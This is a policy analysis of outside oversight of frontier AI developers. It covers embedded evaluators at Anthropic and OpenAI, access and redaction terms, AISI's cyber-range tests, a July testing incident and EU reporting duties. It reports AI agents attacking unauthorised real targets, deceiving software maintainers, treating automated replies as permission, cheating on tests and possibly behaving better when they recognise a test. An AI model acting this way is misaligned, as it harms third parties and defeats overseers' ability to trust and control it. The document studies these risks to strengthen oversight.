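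In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued, without finally deciding whether the law is constitutional. He accepted that information about training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI's claims were too general to show that it had one at stake. A developer might still succeed if it identified a particular secret and showed how publication would destroy it. Anthropic might be able to do this for the methods it removed from METR's report.

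Confidential reporting is legally safer than public disclosure, because a secret keeps most of its value when the regulator or reviewer who receives it must protect it. This is one reason a trusted reviewer looks like an attractive compromise.

### Whether a trusted reviewer is enough

METR's work at Anthropic supports this compromise. METR compared private evidence with a public report and told readers that the report understated the acceleration. The public learned something important that Anthropic had not told it, while Anthropic kept its methods secret.

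But the compromise works best when the reviewer has a factual question to settle, such as whether a developer ran a test or whether a published number matches the internal one, because any competent reviewer should reach the same answer. The questions in METR's assessment were harder. METR's own team disagreed, and different ways of analysing the tests gave results from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Another group with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and readers would have had no way to tell which group was right.

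Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, anticipated this problem six weeks before the assessment appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. She therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Developers could then learn from each other's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who do not stand to profit from faster progress could join the debate over standards. The public could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which matters a great deal when companies choose their own evaluators.

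Cotra's argument is persuasive about evaluators in general, but it does not show that Anthropic should have published its methods. She acknowledges that reviewers will have to accept some redactions to protect intellectual property. Where the evidence would show others how to make faster progress, it might be better to give a second, independent team the same access and publish both teams' conclusions. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would learn whether the two teams interpreted it the same way. So far METR is the only evaluator that Anthropic has named in its highest tier.

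Trust in the reviewer also does not shorten the delay before a review is published. METR published its doubts about the mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research moves twice as fast, a review that takes the same time covers a smaller share of the work done by the time it is published. The embedded team could shorten the delay because it can see new evidence as it arrives.

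Under the announced terms, METR can publish its findings but cannot halt a training run or a release. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. McCandlish did not say whether he agreed, but he promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

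## OpenAI's outside assessors: who controls access and publication

Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test its models before release. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, attempts to subvert oversight and skill at hacking. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model is not enough and evaluators need to work inside the company.

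Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is still using a model internally. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment within the company or corrupt its successor, and a test shortly before release would come too late. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. That seems right, because the attack was led by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

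Risk also depends on a company's procedures. Testers with access only to the model can't find out whether the company monitors every use of it, or how staff respond to a warning. OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' message board on 27 June and let the test continue, and no examination of the model would have revealed that decision.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which specialists call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could seem harmless in them and act differently afterwards. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Records of a model's ordinary work should help too, since the model has less reason to suspect a test.

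Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can, but argues that outside specialists can apply what they learn at one developer to others, and can examine sensitive material while publishing only their conclusion. Sharing expertise this way works only if several developers agree to such reviews.

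### The terms of the four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the clearest accounts of the terms of the assessments. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for studying how AI models behave.

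| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved copies from different stages), with relevant code, data and results | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; transcripts of earlier runs; safety case documents |
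| Interviews | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | None mentioned |
| Publication | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | One report under Transluce's editorial control, covering released models only |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
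| What the assessor may say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI agreed not to hide data from Apollo merely because it could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, left out this promise when it reported that the company can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The omission makes OpenAI's power over unfavourable findings sound greater than it is. A similar rule covers publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but "not simply because a finding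 is unfavorable".

OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a finding, so readers may be unable to check a critical conclusion. The rule also depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. A company that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in its evidence. Apollo's best protection is probably its right to tell readers how much a redaction matters.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public would not learn this from its report. This gap is serious because an internal research model led the Hugging Face attack. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.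 During the pilot, Transluce may ask for more access, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

METR's assessment is broader. According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and will be able to query checkpoints from the run and study records of the model's training, tests and the alerts it set off. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitors.

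In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use these methods to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find faults in the models and improve their alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some as the work progresses. Mother Jones considers these terms the vaguest of the four. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may do more than the other assessors to make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will probably learn less from its work about whether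 OpenAI's claims are true.

These terms still improve on those of a few months earlier, because Apollo and Transluce can now at least tell readers when missing evidence matters. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

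### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

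Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it finds one, publish that without OpenAI's attestation. But if the employee adds that a manager knew about the gap and decided to continue, and nobody wrote this down, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm a claim that may embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it declined to attest to a claim, but they may not learn what the claim was.

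The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an assessor that published every private remark would soon publish some false ones. The rule also doesn't amount to a veto, since Apollo is free to find its own proof.

The approval rule for conversations is harder to defend. Assessors need staff to tell them which records exist, which ones matter, and why the company made a decision. The Hugging Face investigators needed a statistical check to discover how many transcripts they lacked, which an employee who knew the system might have quickly told them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading of the agreements, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

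Employees with serious complaints are probably the least willing to have OpenAI told before they speak to an assessor. California's SB 53 would give them little help, because its whistleblower protections do not cover reports to an outside assessor. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. That helps if the assessor already knows whom to ask for, but an employee who wants to speak in confidence still needs OpenAI's permission.

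### Altman's pledge and the White House accord

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with "employee-like access" to internal systems. The November agreements do not provide this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the pilots and hopes they will lead to the access Altman promised, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge.

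OpenAI instead linked the assessments to a weaker promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page document on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding".

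Under the accord's four layers, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside reviewer, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the rest. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside reviewer is to be "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will independently assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

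That clause calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a poorly designed monitor could pass if it worked as designed. The clause does not define independence or say how much the reviewer must see. Reports go to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish them. The accord also leaves open the choice of auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to develop common standards. OpenAI's agreements plausibly meet these terms, and go further in that most of the assessors will publish reports or findings. The accord mentions that its steps might later become law. If legislators copied the auditor clause unchanged, they would require very little beyond what OpenAI already does.

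### Who chooses and pays the assessor

OpenAI selected all four assessors, and it must also approve each Transluce employee who will work in its offices. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which are sensible checks before giving outsiders access to valuable systems. OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic, though nothing suggests that it has.

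Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space. METR is also unpaid, but developers give it free use of their models.

Accenture, a consulting company, has much closer ties to the developer it will assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A damaging report on Anthropic could therefore hurt their joint business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant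 business with the laboratories they assess.

Because of its size, Accenture could probably withstand losing one client better than a small research group could, and it could supply a larger team than METR's six people at Anthropic. But even if no single fee matters much, the joint business gives Accenture a reason to avoid a quarrel. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled how to fund evaluators, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

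Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo ask better questions, but it may also make it awkward to criticise methods Apollo helped examine.

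Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report while negotiating access for the second. OpenAI needn't threaten anything for this to matter, because the assessor knows who decides whether it can continue. (Researchers have tested in other industries whether changing who pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports.)

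METR can avoid this dependence with some developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models that METR carried out without the involvement of either Chinese company, because anyone can download and run those models. For the unreleased models and internal procedures that worry Apollo most, an evaluator needs the developer's permission unless a law grants access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the resulting relationship a "lopsided power dynamic".

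### The reasons for the limits

CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI has ways to reduce that risk. In the summer review of its monitors, it had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The November programme adds rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods". Once an evaluator has accepted such precautions, the fear of leaks is a weaker reason to restrict which employees they may speak to, but still a fairly good reason to withhold details of a model's design that are irrelevant to the question under review.

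OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which was one of the seven principles it published in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Software companies commonly ask for the same thing, because a description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. That is a good argument for delay when the problem is a gap in a monitoring system, which OpenAI may be able to close in weeks. But if assessors find that a model is deceptive and nobody knows how to correct it, waiting for a repair could delay publication indefinitely, which a fixed deadline would prevent.

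Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the narrow scope by saying the company gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Some narrowing is unavoidable because a small team can't study everything, and Apollo's four months will achieve more on one well-chosen problem than on ten. But a problem may lie outside the agreed claims. The chance of detection (d) in the earlier calculation can be written as the share of the important evidence an assessor sees, multiplied by the chance that it recognises a defect in that evidence. With invented numbers, an assessor who sees half of the evidence and recognises 80% of the defects in it has a d of 0.4. Recognising every defect in that half would raise d to only 0.5, while seeing all of the evidence with the same skill would raise it to 0.8.

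Raila's defence was that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. There is indeed no standard for access, but there is a published one for the conditions under which assessors work, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document its terms in its final report. Anthropic, which also had secrets to protect, had given METR broader access a month earlier without waiting for an industry standard.

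More access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents. An embedded assessor can partly make up for this by studying what models did in real use, which makes access to internal records important. Even if an assessor reached a clear finding, the company would decide what to do next. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and its safety committee over access and redactions, but its published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release.

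## Government and contractor testing of dangerous models: the security objection

Developers have security reasons for limiting what outsiders see and publish, in addition to protecting trade secrets. Findings about a model's dangerous abilities might help attackers. Giving more people access also gives thieves more routes to break in. A test can also cause harm, because the tester is trying to get the model to do something dangerous.

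The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has faced all three problems. It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and in July 2026 agents in one of its tests acted against real people.

### What AISI tested

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test of Anthropic's model in April 2026. In one, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other used simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. An attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the results for a newer version of the model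 in May.

Those tests measured what a model could do when told to attack. In September AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to touch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. It counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

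In December AISI reported on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, gives the number of runs.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of 32 steps |
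| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site | Not completed |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated unauthorised attack | Completed in 29.2% of runs |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed all 11 uninterrupted runs |
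| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed all 12 runs |

The September figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private model-testing company Irregular, found a sharp increase in hacking ability over Sol. But skill doesn't explain how Astra handled permission. In many runs Astra first sought consent for an attack, and an automatic response left the decision to the model. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

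These results have limits. The ranges used for Mythos Preview had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Zero Energy also had no security staff responding to attacks, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In the September test, Astra may have detected that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

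### Whether publishing the results helps attackers

AISI's April post gives success rates, the number of attempts and the limits of the tests. It names no flaws and includes no reusable attack instructions. An attacker can still learn from it which model is most worth stealing or misusing, but people with access to several models can find out which is best at hacking by trying them. Defenders had no comparable way to learn about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release.

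Defenders also needed to know early. In a separate study, AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, defenders had from April until sometime between August and November to prepare before attackers could run a comparable model without any developer's safeguards. If AISI had kept its conclusion secret, defenders would have lost much of that time.

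The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, used the December results in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists its advice, which includes fixing flaws within hours instead of days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can repair. Peter Haigh of the NCSC admitted that none of the advice was new and that only the urgency had changed. An organisation can act on such a warning without knowing how the models got in.

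The objection is much stronger against publishing a working attack, or the questions and answers from a test on biological weapons, because these could directly help someone do harm. Publishing test questions would also let developers train their models on them, which would spoil the test. AISI's practice shows that a tester can leave out these details and still tell the public what it needs to know about the size of the danger.

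### What a government can see and what it can require

State testers can use information that most private reviewers never get. Developers let AISI test their models with some safety filters switched off, and AISI notes that state evaluators can also use national security information. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, officials could compare its answers with secret knowledge of the steps at which people usually fail. The developer would receive the detailed results to improve its safeguards, while the public would learn only whether the model gave meaningful help and how confident the testers were.

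The public would then have to trust the government's judgement, much as readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted. The government also has its own interests. It may want AI companies to invest in the country, or want a model's hacking ability for its intelligence services. Testers from a second country could check its judgement. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, though separate tests would have been a better check.

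AISI has no power of its own to make a developer act on its findings. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the body's original name, gives it the job of informing policymaking, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with US and UK government testers as voluntary. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could therefore release the model anyway and refuse access to the next one. In the earlier calculation, AISI can raise the chance of detection (d), but the response (r) depends mostly on the developer. The European Union, by contrast, has given its regulator powers over developers.

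Testing a model before release does not guarantee that the public will learn the results by then. AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, but AISI did not publish its finding about unauthorised attacks until 28 September.

### Whether wider access makes theft more likely

The safety of outside access depends on the kind of access reviewers get as well as how many reviewers there are. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, sets out the risks of different types of access and ways to reduce them. It draws on discussions with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. A reviewer who reads monitoring records on a company laptop has little opportunity to steal a model's weights, while one who runs the model with its filters off has something much more useful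 to a criminal than an ordinary subscription.

How much reviewers add to the risk of theft depends on their own security. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 2,000 employees with sensitive access, each with an independent 0.01% chance per year of enabling a theft. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18.1% a year. Adding 20 reviewers who are as well protected as the employees raises it to 18.3%. If each reviewer instead has a 1% chance per year of enabling a theft, it rises to 33%.

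Fear of theft is a good reason to require outside reviewers to follow the developer's security rules, but it is a weak reason to exclude a few reviewers who agree to do so.

The tester also has secrets to protect, and an agent under test may discover them. In April AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

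### When tests reached real systems

Three months later, an AISI test caused trouble outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared an older cyber range with a new one using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's.

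In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the same run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) therefore included an unauthorised action, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online.

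In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had at least one reason to reconsider, because on 21 July it had reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

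AISI's instructions were also at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. Both statements can be true if the prompt didn't mention the wider internet.

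Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but not enough. When AISI rewrote the prompt in the September simulation to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

Other tests have gone wrong too. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. AISI also cites an August Reuters report, based on reporting by The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI.

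These cases are a serious objection to careless testing, whoever runs it. The Hugging Face breach, which did more damage than AISI found in its own case, came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. A ban on outside testers would leave developers running the same dangerous tests with fewer people to notice their mistakes. AISI also published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and included the decisions that reflected badly on it.

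### Rules for isolation and liability

AISI staff must now justify any decision to give a model internet access. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block a forbidden action as it happens, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that relying on detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

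The cases support requiring a tester who switches off a model's filters to also cut it off from the internet, which is a stricter rule than AISI's. The tester can copy any software tools the agents need into the closed environment beforehand. A tester who thinks a live connection is essential should have to get approval from someone outside the project, limit the connection to named sites, and have a person on duty who can end the run.

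AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, which proved useful when a setup error put the models further inside the simulated network than planned. The error only made the results harder to interpret, whereas with a live connection, a mistake of that kind might have given the models a route to somebody else's computers. Testers will keep making mistakes, so the isolation should withstand at least one.

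A closed simulation may be less realistic, and a model may recognise it as a test, but testing on the open internet would involve strangers who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

Liability is harder to settle because several parties may have contributed to the harm. In AISI's case, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, while AISI switched off the classifiers, opened the internet connection and wrote the faulty prompt. In Anthropic's case, the environment belonged to a third party. A company that is broken into shouldn't have to work out whose mistake was decisive before it is compensated.

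One sensible rule would make the developer compensate anyone harmed by a test, whoever ran it. The developer could then recover the money from a tester that had broken agreed isolation rules. The developer usually has far more money than the tester and profits from the model. If it were liable only for its own tests, it would have a reason to leave the riskiest ones to small contractors. A government that runs a test should pay for harm caused by its own decisions.

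Developers might respond to such a rule by allowing fewer tests, which is a drawback while testing remains voluntary. Unlimited liability for testers would be worse, because one accident could bankrupt a small nonprofit and fear of one might deter others. A cap on what a careful tester can owe, backed by insurance, would reduce that danger. Testers who ignore the isolation rules should lose the protection of the cap.

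### Telling the maker first

Security researchers already have a procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for publishing dangerous information about ordinary software. The person who finds a flaw first tells the maker in private, and the maker then prepares a fix and sends it to users. After an agreed period, often 90 days, the finder publishes the flaw. The delay protects users until they have the fix, and the deadline gives the maker a reason not to ignore the report.

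The procedure works well for the software around an AI model. In July 2025 CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI initially thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but later built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI described the findings publicly in September 2025 as an example of outside testers helping it fix security problems quickly.

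A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, fits the procedure less well. The developer can often block the specific wording a tester reports. But in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method for producing jailbreaks that worked against even the best-defended systems. Blocking jailbreaks one at a time may do little against a method that can produce more. If there is no reliable fix by the deadline, the tester can publish that the safeguards fail and how often, and keep the method private.

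The procedure is least suited to faults in how a model tends to behave. OpenAI can't send customers a patch that stops Astra from attacking unauthorised targets, as a software company could for a faulty line of code. More training may make the behaviour rarer without showing that it has gone, and AISI warns that its methods, which draw on past incidents, may miss new kinds of failure.

There is also less reason to delay publication. A thief can use a description of an unrepaired software flaw to break in, but gains little from knowing that Astra sometimes exceeds its instructions. The people who run the model need to know this so that they can restrict its access. The deadline for publishing such a fault should give the developer time, perhaps a few days, to restrict the model's access or withdraw it. Publication should then go ahead whether or not anyone has found a fix.

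If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model later, because it can't recall the copies. A tester would have to report a fault before release for the warning to prevent much harm.

Someone other than the developer may need the warning most urgently. Before AISI published its account of the July incident, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. Testers should do the same for victims even while still negotiating with the developer over what to publish.

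### Who should receive what

The security objection justifies giving different people different information. A reasonable division would be as follows.

| Recipient | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Conclusions, success rates, test conditions and accounts of incidents | Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, with its classifiers off |
| Vetted reviewers | Transcripts, detailed test designs and internal records, on secure equipment | Transcripts of AISI's July runs, for the independent review it plans with METR |
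| Governments | Working attacks, weapons-related details and relevant intelligence | A jailbreak that still defeats a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons |

Vetted reviewers may sometimes need material from the last row, for example to check a government's conclusion about weapons, and a government could clear a few of them to see it. Most of this material should also have a date for reviewing whether it must stay secret. Once a developer has fixed a software flaw, there is little reason to keep it secret, but instructions for making a weapon may remain dangerous for decades.

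## The European Union: confidential reports to a regulator

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to test a model and make its developer act on the results. The UK's AISI can test models but can't make developers act on what it finds. Under the EU's rules, developers also send documents in confidence to an office whose job is to examine them. These documents are fuller than the ones California's SB 53 makes developers publish, which no agency has to check.

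### How the act and the code fit together

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the act, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission while still developing the model.

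According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is acceptable.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the Commission appointed, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the four duties apply either way. A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies with the act, while *Article 55* requires any other developer to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

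Most of the developers concerned have signed the code, according to the European Commission. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among them. xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said that month that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

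### What a signatory gives the AI Office

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days after the company confirms it | A summary, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, on the same condition |
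| Serious-incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, followed by updates | No duty to publish |

The model report is closer to a safety case than to an ordinary system card, because the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it has left, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The code forbids signatories from continuing to develop, sell or use a model whose risks they have not judged acceptable.

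But the AI Office does not have to approve the report and may first see it on the day of release. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version with the developer's reasons for going ahead with the release.

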